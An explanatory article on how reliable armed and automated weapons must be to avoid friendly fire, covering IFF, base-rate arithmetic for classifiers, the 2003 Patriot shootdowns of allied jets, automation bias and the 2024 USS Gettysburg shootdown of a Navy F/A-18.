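# How reliable must military robots be to avoid harming their own side?

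## What it means for an armed robot to be safe for its own side

Fratricide, also called friendly fire, is harm that a force does to its own or allied personnel or equipment. For some decades, armed forces have used machines that detect objects, classify them and in some cases fire on them with little human input. Armed robots in this broad sense include guns that shoot down incoming missiles, drones that circle until they find a target, and unmanned boats. They operate close to the troops, ships and aircraft they are meant to protect, so someone has to decide how reliable they must be before they are used there.

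It is harder to establish that newer weapons are safe for their own side, because part of their behaviour may be learned from data instead of set by written rules. Engineers can check a written rule by reading it, but they mostly have to judge a learned component by how it performs in tests.

### Fratricide, unintended engagement and degrees of autonomy

*Who Goes There* (1993), a US Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress after the Gulf War, defined fratricide broadly, to include all casualties from US or allied weapons fired at US or allied personnel. The US Army's training command used a narrower definition that excludes accidents such as a faulty shell. Both definitions cover an incident on 27 February 1991, when, at night and in the rain, a US tank crew mistook two US infantry fighting vehicles for Iraqi ones and fired on them, killing a soldier.

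An unintended engagement is the use of force against a person or object that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. This definition closely follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. In one example, also from 1991, a US missile built to home on enemy radar failed to acquire its intended target, locked on to an American radar and wounded two soldiers.

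The two terms overlap but do not mean the same thing. The radar case was both an unintended engagement and fratricide. A missile that hits a civilian bus is an unintended engagement but not fratricide. The tank crew in the rain committed fratricide, but they hit the vehicles they aimed at and were wrong only about whose they were. The Office of Technology Assessment found that almost all fratricide had this form, a deliberate but mistaken human decision. When a machine chooses the target, there may be no human decision about that particular object. The result can then be compared only with the intention the commander formed beforehand, in general terms.

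The Department of Defense sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile launched at one particular formation of tanks, engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. A model of tank does not count as a target group. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the Israeli Harpy drone as an example. The Harpy circles over an area for up to nine hours, compares radar emissions with a stored library of enemy radars, and dives on a match. Ordinary software can do this without machine learning.

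The Department of Defense calls an autonomous weapon operator-supervised if it fires on its own while a person watches and can stop it. Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that protects ships against missiles, can work this way. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that these labels are still disputed. Practice may also be changing. According to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor.

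Automated air defences provide the best evidence of how safe armed robots are for their own side. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017), by an analyst on the US Joint Staff, noted that American defensive systems had used lethal force autonomously for decades, and CSIS counted dozens of militaries that use missile defences of this kind. No other type of armed robot has spent so long in service with friendly aircraft overhead, and some of the failures, above all the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003, led to official inquiries. Hall concluded from the record that such weapons need safeguards against fratricide and premature fire, but gave no rate for either. The record probably makes robots in general look safer than they are. Air defences mostly guard a known place against aircraft and missiles, and the older ones follow written rules, so their job is easier than that of a ground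 robot among infantry.

### Reliable, safe, trustworthy

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its function for a stated time under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, whether or not the system performs its function. A gun that fires every time on command is perfectly reliable but may still be unsafe, because the command can be wrong or the barrel can point at a friendly position. If the gun never fires, it is completely unreliable, but no one is at risk from its bullets.

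The Department of Defense's definition of failure says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, and "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A requirement for an armed robot therefore needs at least two numbers, one for how rarely it harms its own side and another for how often it stops an attacker, since either is easy to meet alone.

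Trustworthiness is the degree to which evidence justifies depending on a system for a given use, and assurance is that evidence together with the argument built on it. The same system can be trustworthy for one use but not for another. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that an identification device that is right 90 percent of the time would be adequate as a last check on top of soldiers' eyes and common sense, but disastrous as a replacement for them. Trust is what the troops believe about a system, whether or not the evidence supports it. Hall worried that they would refuse to use a weapon they distrusted. The opposite error is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

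### One engagement, from detection to abort

The sensor on a weapon that guards a base first registers a detection, which may be a bird, a decoy or nothing at all. Software then joins successive detections into a track, the running record of one object's position, speed and assumed identity. The Office of Technology Assessment described how a track can break when a surveillance radar loses an aircraft behind a mountain or merges it with another flying close by. Afterwards, the track no longer shows which aircraft took off from the enemy airfield. A friendly aircraft can be labeled hostile in this way even if nobody misjudged its appearance.

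The next step is combat identification, which means deciding whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral. Location and heading matter as much as appearance, and all three can mislead at once. In 1991 a group of US tanks had just destroyed two Iraqi tanks when two more vehicles appeared, moving in the same direction. Radio reports placed all of the neighbouring unit's vehicles behind the US tanks. One gunner noticed the hot wheels typical of US infantry vehicles in his thermal sight and called out to hold fire. The vehicles belonged to American scouts who had strayed ahead of their unit and were heading west while reporting that they were heading north. The mistake about their location had very nearly caused the tank crews to identify them as hostile, and software that gave weight to position and heading would have started from the same bad evidence.

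Rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when force is allowed, determine whether to fire on a contact that hasn't been clearly identified. Defenders of an aircraft carrier treat an unknown aircraft coming towards them as hostile until it is identified as friendly, because a single attacker can do enormous damage. Fighters covering a wide area, with other defences behind them, assume that an unknown aircraft might be friendly. Somebody has to decide in advance which assumption an autonomous weapon will make, and a weapon that uses the carrier's rule over a crowded battlefield will kill people on its own side.

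Firing a weapon can endanger friendly forces even when no one has been misidentified. In January 1991, a Maverick missile from a US aircraft malfunctioned in flight and hit a Marine vehicle, killing seven. A month later, the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a decoy rocket launched by the battleship USS Missouri and slightly damaged the Missouri. Robots that move can also move out of control. A turret that swings outside its sector, or a vehicle that keeps driving, can carry a working gun towards people the software has identified correctly.

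The last step is the abort, which fails if the weapon does not stop. During a night battle in the Second World War, the cruiser USS Montpelier opened fire on an American destroyer, whose crew got a ceasefire call through by radio before any shell did damage. Modern weapons seldom leave that much time, because the first shot is often fatal. The Department of Defense wants a weapon to break off or ask the operator if it cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. That helps only if the machine can detect that it has exceeded those limits and a stop command can reach it through jamming.

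An enemy can interfere at every one of these steps. Hall listed false signals, hacking and, at worst, seizure of the weapon. An enemy can also use deception to exploit a safeguard. In January 1945 German tanks waited for an American barrage to begin and then shelled the leading US battalion. As the Germans intended, the Americans thought their own guns were hitting them and halted the barrage. The US division later adopted a rule to finish planned barrages whatever the forward units reported, which may have contributed to real fratricide.

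### What an IFF reply proves

The oldest technical safeguard against mistaken identity is identification friend or foe (IFF). A shooter's equipment sends a coded radio question, and equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. Both messages need encryption. Without it, an enemy could give the right answer and pass as a friend, or ask the right question and make friendly aircraft reveal themselves. An enemy could also record a valid exchange and replay it, so the codes must change often and every friendly unit must receive the new ones. Some US air defence units in Europe complained that handling the codes stifled their training.

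A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. An airliner, an ally without compatible equipment, or a friendly aircraft whose set is broken or loaded with yesterday's code may also fail to reply. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 tracks include 10 hostile aircraft, none of which reply, and 990 friendly ones, 95 percent of which reply properly. About 50 friendly aircraft would stay silent alongside the 10 hostile ones, so about five in six silent tracks would be friendly. The Office of Technology Assessment also concluded that where the United States dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft is probably friendly and a missing reply will probably not justify firing.

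Positive evidence of an enemy has to come from elsewhere, such as the way an engine's spinning blades alter a radar echo. But that method identifies the engine, and very different aircraft can use the same type, as the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport do. Similarly, in the 1991 Gulf War, Syrian allies drove the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqi enemy.

### Why a good classifier can flag as many friends as enemies

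All this evidence leads to a judgement of probability, which depends as much on the mix of objects in the sky as on the quality of the classifier, the software that sorts them. Suppose that 10 of the same 1,000 tracks are hostile and the other 990 are friendly. If the classifier catches 95 percent of hostile tracks and wrongly flags only 1 percent of friendly ones, it will flag an average of 9.5 hostile tracks and 9.9 friendly ones. Slightly more than half of the tracks it flags as hostile will therefore be friendly.

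Under the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged track is hostile equal the odds before flagging, 10 to 990, multiplied by the ratio of the two flagging rates, 95 to 1, which comes to about 0.96. A flagged track is therefore slightly more likely to be a friend than an enemy, because friends outnumber enemies 99 to 1 and a flag multiplies the odds by only 95. If half the tracks had been hostile, the same classifier would have flagged 475 enemies and 5 friends.

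The robot's designers can require stronger evidence before it flags a track as hostile. The first row below is the case worked through above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for stricter thresholds.

| Hostile tracks caught | Friendly tracks flagged | Attackers missed, of 10 | Friends flagged, of 990 | Friends among all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 0.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
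| 80% | 0.1% | 2 | 1.0 | 11% |
| 60% | 0.01% | 4 | 0.1 | 2% |

The strictest setting almost never endangers friendly forces directly, but it lets through eight times as many attackers as the loosest, and those attackers kill friendly forces. The Office of Technology Assessment drew total losses as a U-shaped curve. As rules tighten, losses first fall because there is less fratricide, then rise because more of the enemy survive to shoot. Some critics alleged that in 1991 strict identification rules spared an Iraqi fighter that went on to down a US jet, but the Pentagon thought a surface-to-air missile was the more likely cause.

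A better classifier can flag fewer friends without missing more enemies, but it would have to be much better. To keep 95 percent detection with only one friend in every twenty flagged tracks, the false-flag rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent, or one friendly track in 2,000. Any such rate holds only for conditions like those of the test. If friendly aircraft in a real war look different from the ones in the data (a distribution shift) and the false-flag rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent, the classifier flags about 20 friends along with the same 9.5 enemies.

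### How often people shoot their own side

Human-operated forces are the standard of comparison, and their record is poor. The best-documented count comes from the 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire caused 35 of 148 US combat deaths (24 percent) and 72 of 467 non-fatal combat injuries (15 percent). The combined rate is 107 of 615, or 17 percent, the same figure Garamone (1999) reported for the Pentagon's news service in *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties*.

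The 24 percent looks worse than it should for two reasons. Iraqi forces killed few Americans, so each mistake had a large effect on the percentage, and US tank rounds left traces of uranium that revealed errors that would have gone unnoticed in earlier wars. The figures cover only American casualties, so they leave out nine British soldiers whom US aircraft killed with Maverick missiles. Still, the old rule of thumb that friendly fire causes 2 percent of casualties was almost certainly far too low. Detailed casualty surveys from the Pacific and Burma in the Second World War, and from Vietnam, put the share between 11 and 14 percent under the Army's narrower definition.

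Friendly fire results from poor coordination as well as misidentification. An Army officer whom Garamone quoted blamed weapons that kill at longer range than their crews can tell friend from foe, which is surely part of the problem. But in an Army review of 58 direct-fire incidents from three earlier wars, poor coordination was the main cause in 45 percent and misidentification in 26 percent. A RAND study of 18 cases from mock battles at a US training centre found that half were avoidable had the shooter known where the neighbouring friendly unit was. Only about one in six strictly needed an IFF device. A robot that classified targets very well but had poor information about where its own side was would still have most of the problem.

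People still make these mistakes with current equipment. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack, according to a statement by CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). All six aircrew survived. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* pointed to at least one Kuwaiti fighter, which would make it a pilot's error rather than a machine's, but CENTCOM declined to comment on that while it investigated.

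These casualty counts are not enough to compare a robot with people. Nobody recorded how many friendly vehicles and aircraft the same crews looked at and correctly left alone. Without that number, nobody can calculate an error rate per decision from the Gulf War figures, and a robot's designers would need that rate to claim that it does better than people.

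## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

In the thirty days of major combat in Iraq in 2003, batteries of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were guarding. They also shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen, and a third friendly jet fired on a Patriot radar. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by single aircraft) in a region with some 60 Patriot batteries. These figures come from the public summary of a classified report by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice.

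### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van from which a small crew controls them. According to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), one officer in the van identifies tracks and decides whether to engage, and an assistant fires the missile. Friendly tracks appear in green, unknown ones in amber and hostile ones in red.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's computer proposes a target and the crew must approve it before the system fires, while in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop a nuclear salvo at the edge of space. Safeguard's users would have tolerated a high risk of error because a missed warhead would have been so destructive. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where more objects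 can be mistaken for missiles. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, recalled that when it entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use automatic mode. Crews switched it on in 1991 to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage every step. By 2002 Army guidance had made it the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

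In Iraq the batteries had orders to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home on radars, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. In both shootdowns, the system had classified what it was tracking as a missile.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in the time zone used in the RAF's records), a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft, the second of a pair, was at nearly 18,000 feet and had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

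The Patriot crew's screen showed the Tornado with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The computer classified tracks by flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because its programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The board wanted much tighter criteria that reflected the known threat from Iraq.

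A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the mistake. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, and ground crew had checked the Tornado's before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any interrogation during the mission. It suspected a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. The RAF had procedures for flying home without IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew theirs had failed. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. This was perhaps because the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States and it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

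The missing equipment also cut the crew off from the wider air picture. The board thought that with this picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time for this decision at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement, but neither account explains the difference. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but Patriot crews had learned to engage early.

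According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command also investigated, blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's failed IFF, and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The RAF board listed the IFF fault as only one of eight contributory factors. A more reliable transponder would make such accidents rarer, but as long as the Patriot's criteria for identifying a missile also match a descending jet, any aircraft whose transponder fails near a battery could be misidentified in the same way.

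### The F-16

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile in response, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to the Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board recorded that the pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. A Washington Post report, quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces -- Again* (2003), added that the Patriot had apparently prepared to fire.

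Much less is public about this case. The Defense Science Board's summary does not mention what the Patriot's screen showed, whether the F-16's IFF replied or how long anyone had to react. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claimed that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. If so, nobody was supervising it. The summary doesn't mention that either, and the claim is best treated as a rumour.

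The incident shows that troops may attack a weapon that threatens their own side. One F-16 pilot, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, complained that Patriots regularly locked on to the pilots' aircraft and said that one fewer radar could now do so. After Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, died, UPI (2003) reported that he had named avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns in his last e-mail home.

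### The F/A-18

White died on 2 April near Karbala, on his way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk in an F/A-18. By then, according to Hawley in *Patriot Wars*, commanders had put the launchers on standby while keeping the batteries in automatic mode, because they wanted a second look before any shot. The system could select a target but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

That day the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. The missile was a PAC-3, a newer type that destroys its target by hitting it and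 uses its own seeker for the final approach. With no ballistic missile to find, the seeker locked onto White's jet.

The official accounts differ from Hawley's. Central Command's summary, in a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, stated that the battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and that the headquarters then made the same mistake. The Defense Science Board also wrote that the system had classified an aircraft as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's version, there was nothing where the computer had placed its target. If he is right, a better way of telling jets from missiles might not have saved White, and IFF could not have exposed the error, because neither a phantom nor a real missile would reply. Hawley's version is probably closer to what happened, because his team had studied documents from the inquiries and he explains the order and the launch in more detail,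 but it is a personal account from fourteen years later. The Board's summary does not record whether White's IFF worked or how much time the crews had.

An Army inquiry concluded that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight, and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

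### Postol's ghost targets

Theodore Postol, a weapons expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that two nearby Patriot radars in the same operating mode could interfere with each other and produce false tracks.

A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If a second radar's pulse bounces off the same aircraft and reaches the first radar slightly later, the first radar may treat it as another echo of its own pulse and place a false object, or ghost, beyond the aircraft. In Postol's notation, the extra distance is half of *c·dt + dR*, where *c* is the speed of light, *dt* is the delay between the pulses and *dR* is the difference in the length of their paths. A delay of 0.1 milliseconds makes *c·dt* 30 kilometres, so if the paths are about equal, the ghost appears 15 kilometres behind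 the aircraft. Because the ghost is farther away along the same upward line of sight, it also appears higher and seems to move sideways faster. Postol calculated that for certain aircraft heights and distances between the radars, the ghost would match the altitude, speed and rate of descent of a short-range ballistic missile.

There is fairly good evidence that false tracks occurred. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes the television reporter Robert Riggs, who found that ghost missiles had appeared on Patriot screens hundreds of times before and during the invasion. The Register (2004) carried an eyewitness account of a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting in and shouting at a crew not to fire. Hawley also mentions interference in his account of the F/A-18, but doesn't identify another Patriot as its source.

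Postol's explanation is much weaker for the Tornado. In Dawn's *Pentagon accused of cover-up over downing of UK plane*, he rejected the official account and argued that the anti-radiation missile was also a ghost. But he was inferring from published material, while the RAF board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. The board found that the Tornado's flight profile met the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Outsiders can't check Postol's explanation against the radar data for either shootdown, because the full Defense Science Board report is classified and Hawley described the inquiry reports he drew on as classified too.

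### Two shots out of eleven

Hawley reported in a 2007 study for the Army Research Laboratory that 18 percent of Patriot engagements were fratricides. Two of the 11 engagements by US units were against friendly jets, and the other nine were against ballistic missiles. The F-16 incident is not counted because the Patriot never fired. With so few engagements, the long-run rate could be well above or below 18 percent.

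The two shootdowns occurred in 41,000 friendly sorties, a rate of one in 20,500, or about 0.005 percent. The Defense Science Board reckoned that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the rate per observation was lower still. Even with this very low error rate, fratricide made up 18 percent of engagements because there were over 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. For that share to be only 1 percent in the same war, the rate would have had to fall to about one shootdown in 450,000 sorties. These figures are rough, since many of the sorties must never have come within range of a Patriot.

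Such errors are hard to find in a trial. At one shootdown per 20,500 flights, a test with 1,000 friendly flights would have about a 95% chance of ending with no shootdowns.

### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls but warned that there was often too little data to determine exact causes. One was that Mode 4 IFF (identification friend or foe) "performed very poorly". Training exercises had already revealed this, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It recommended finding and fixing the fault and adding other protection, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

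The Board also found that air defences lacked a shared picture of the sky. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Navy ships did not have the communication links and software to routinely exchange data and match their tracks, although commanders tended to assume that they were doing so. A battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak. The Board wanted better situational awareness across all air defence systems.

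The remaining shortfall was in how Patriot operated. Its procedures were largely automatic and its crews were trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a few missiles among thousands of friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training.

Raytheon's spokesman told SpaceNews that the report confirmed that the system had performed as designed. That may be true, since the Board found that the battalions had operated reliably and called their missile defence a substantial success. The computer was also applying its criteria as written when it classified the Tornado as a missile.

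### Why the crews did not overrule the machine

Hawley's study began with a request from Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence. He was worried about what he called the crews' "absolute trust in automation" and asked how to keep them alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". During 2004 the researchers read inquiry documents, interviewed experts and watched Patriot crews train and operate.

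People are bad at staying alert for something that almost never happens. When it does happen, someone who has only been monitoring has to work out what is happening before they can judge whether the machine is right, and a missile engagement may leave no time for that. Automation bias makes it easy to accept the machine's answer instead. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the machine. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made an error of commission. The F/A-18 shootdown doesn't fit either category well, because the tactical director had not decided to fire and had lost track of what the batteries would do.

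Hawley placed little of the blame on the crews. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers never fully fixed the problem, and crew training did not cover it. The developers assumed that operators would compensate but never tested whether they could. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions and trained them through what its own inquiry called "rote drills". After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, the culture around it rewarded quick reactions and unquestioning trust in the system.

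Automation bias is probably only part of the explanation, though. A more sceptical Patriot crew would still have had no Mode 1 codes, no data link and about a minute to decide. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but it could have killed the Patriot crew if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile.

It's also unclear how often crews caught the machine's errors. If ghost missiles appeared hundreds of times, almost none led to a launch. Operators may have recognized the tracks as false, or the tracks may have vanished before anyone had to decide whether to fire. The Defense Science Board's summary does not give the figures needed to tell how often each happened.

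The experts also disagree about the remedy. The Board wanted more human control, and Hawley's team recommended the same in 2004. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews that operators could have more control without slowing the decision much. By 2017 Hawley doubted that people could reliably supervise a complex automated system, and he warned that an inadequately trained crew makes such a system fully automated in practice. He still supported a high level of automation against large missile salvos, which would overwhelm anyone trying to approve each shot.

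### Does the Navy do it better?

The US Navy's Aegis system, which combines radars and missiles on warships, has a similar range of modes to Patriot's, from manual identification to automatic fire. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy nonetheless taught their crews opposite habits. The Army trained small crews to follow the system. The Navy assigns several qualified officers and sailors to identify a track, lets them identify it manually even in an autonomous mode, and warns them in training that parts of the system may fail.

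The comparison is a reasonable description of doctrine but much weaker evidence that the Navy's approach is safer. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach is fail-safe, and the month after they published, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet.

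A 1991 training manual quoted as evidence that the Navy was sceptical of IFF also contains evidence to the contrary. It warns sailors that IFF may be faulty and tells them to get as many air units as possible on the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, it tells them to assume that the contact is an enemy. The Tornado's crew died because a computer and a Patriot crew treated the lack of a correct reply in much the same way.

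The two weapons also work in different circumstances. A warship carries a staffed command centre, while the Patriot battery in Kuwait had a van and a borrowed radio link. Kahn and colleagues give no count of Aegis engagements, or of friendly aircraft that Aegis crews tracked and left alone, so Patriot's rate of two in eleven can't be compared with a Navy rate. In *Patriot Wars*, written for the Washington think tank CNAS, Hawley concluded that Patriot units fell short of nuclear submarines, air traffic control centres and carrier flight decks, which consistently perform well in complex and unpredictable settings.

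### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its controllers. No Patriot fired again during the war. A ballistic missile often arrives before controllers can approve a shot, so the Air Force prevented fratricide largely by giving up missile defence. Luckily, as Hawley noted, no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

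The Army then tried to fix the system. In 2006 it tested new software and a larger command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, because it no longer thought two people in a van could manage engagements. Fratricides and the conditions that lead to them remained "all-too-frequent" during the test, according to Hawley. He thought the test unit's poor training had also weakened the results.

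By 2017 the Army had added oversight of firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system could be wrong. But training was not much longer than before, soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

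The commander who reviewed the RAF inquiry called for every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and for a cockpit warning whenever a Tornado's IFF failed. Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that this work was under way. The lack of a shared air picture lasted longer. In 2026, Defense Daily's opinion piece *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* still described separate radar pictures and units that could not share tracks precise enough to fire on.

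### Requirements for the next weapon

In 2003, Patriot would have scored almost perfectly in a test against missiles alone. To find the faults that killed the three airmen, testers would have needed heavy friendly air traffic, including jets without working IFF descending towards a battery. They would also have needed several Patriot radars running close together, as in the war, and a crew cut off from headquarters.

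These tests matter even more for a learned component. A classifier trained on examples of the same worldwide range of missiles might also have mistaken a descending Tornado for a missile, and the RAF board would have had to find the error by testing the classifier on data from descending jets.

The crew also needs to see how weak the evidence is. The display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, largely because it fit a broad flight profile and the system had received no IFF reply. A better display could have warned that friendly jets sometimes fit the same profile, that the Mode 1 codes were missing and that no other radar had confirmed the track. These warnings might not have been enough, because a crew with a minute to decide can read only so much, and people who trust the machine may ignore its warnings. Testers would have to try the display with real crews.

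Designers should not count a human operator as a safeguard until they have measured how many errors the operator catches. If a system produces 20 false hostile tracks during a campaign, a crew that catches 90 percent of them lets two through, while a crew that catches half lets ten through. Testers can measure this by inserting false tracks into long, quiet watches staffed by ordinary crews. They should also insert realistic attacks and count how many the crew wrongly refuses to engage. The same trials should include routine orders, such as bringing launchers to ready, to check that everyone involved knows which orders will fire a missile.

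## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024

At about 2:30 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy jets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken them for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement whose positions the carrier's aircraft had just bombed. One missile destroyed an F/A-18, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed a second F/A-18. The Gettysburg's screens showed the jets as unknown and people concluded that they were missiles, whereas in 2003 Patriot's computer had itself classified friendly jets as missiles.

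### The night of the shootdown

Air Force Times drew a timeline from the heavily redacted, 152-page investigation that the Navy published in December 2025. The carrier launched its strikes at around 5 p.m. UTC (8 p.m. in Yemen) on 21 December 2024. From about 6 until just after 9 p.m. UTC, the ship's Link 16, the data network that connects ships and aircraft, was down. The Houthis hit back sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors to voice concern. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said that the carrier's group of ships and aircraft had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones.

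The jets then headed back to the carrier. Some of the Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. At 11:25 p.m. the cruiser fired at an F/A-18 that had been refuelling other aircraft. The jet's crew assumed the missile was chasing a drone until it turned towards them. The Gettysburg fired at a second jet 92 seconds later, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025). The second jet's pilot lit his afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle while the missile's motor burned out. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind him. The cruiser nearly fired on a third jet, but someone on board shouted "abort".

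Other people in the group had noticed the mistake by then. At 11:25 a military lawyer on its staff saw friendly symbols on a contact that the group had treated as a cruise missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". But for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, who monitors the fight for the admiral, did not order anyone to cease or hold fire, and the cruiser fired its second missile in that time.

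### What had stopped working

Fortune (2024) reported on the day of the shootdown that it was unclear how a cruiser could make such a mistake when the ships in a group are linked by both radar and radio. Most of those links were in poor condition.

The ship's IFF, which identifies friendly aircraft by their coded replies, had failed repeatedly during the deployment. Crew members quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* said the display sometimes showed stale replies, sometimes left out replies in Mode 5, the current encrypted form, and sometimes showed replies that did not match tracks from the ship's other systems. Intermittent faults like these are harder to notice than a dead system, because the screen still shows some correct replies. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025)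 gives a second-hand figure of 11 breakdowns a day for the ship's identification systems.

Link 16 should have identified friendly aircraft when IFF failed to. Ships and aircraft use it to exchange tracks, air control information and weapons coordination messages. Every unit on the network also transmits its own identity, position and status, so a friendly jet can show up as friendly without anyone having to query it. In the weeks before the shootdown, Link 16 on the Gettysburg had worsened noticeably, with many outages. It came back two hours before the cruiser fired, but investigators still listed a problem with these position reports among the ship's deficiencies.

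Early in the deployment, the Navy had also found "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system, according to a Business Insider report reposted by Ubirata Online. The problems affected identification, track sharing and weapons coordination between ships. According to CAPSS, an Indian think tank, the Gettysburg deployed with known faults in IFF, Link 16 and the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which combines radar data from several ships and aircraft.

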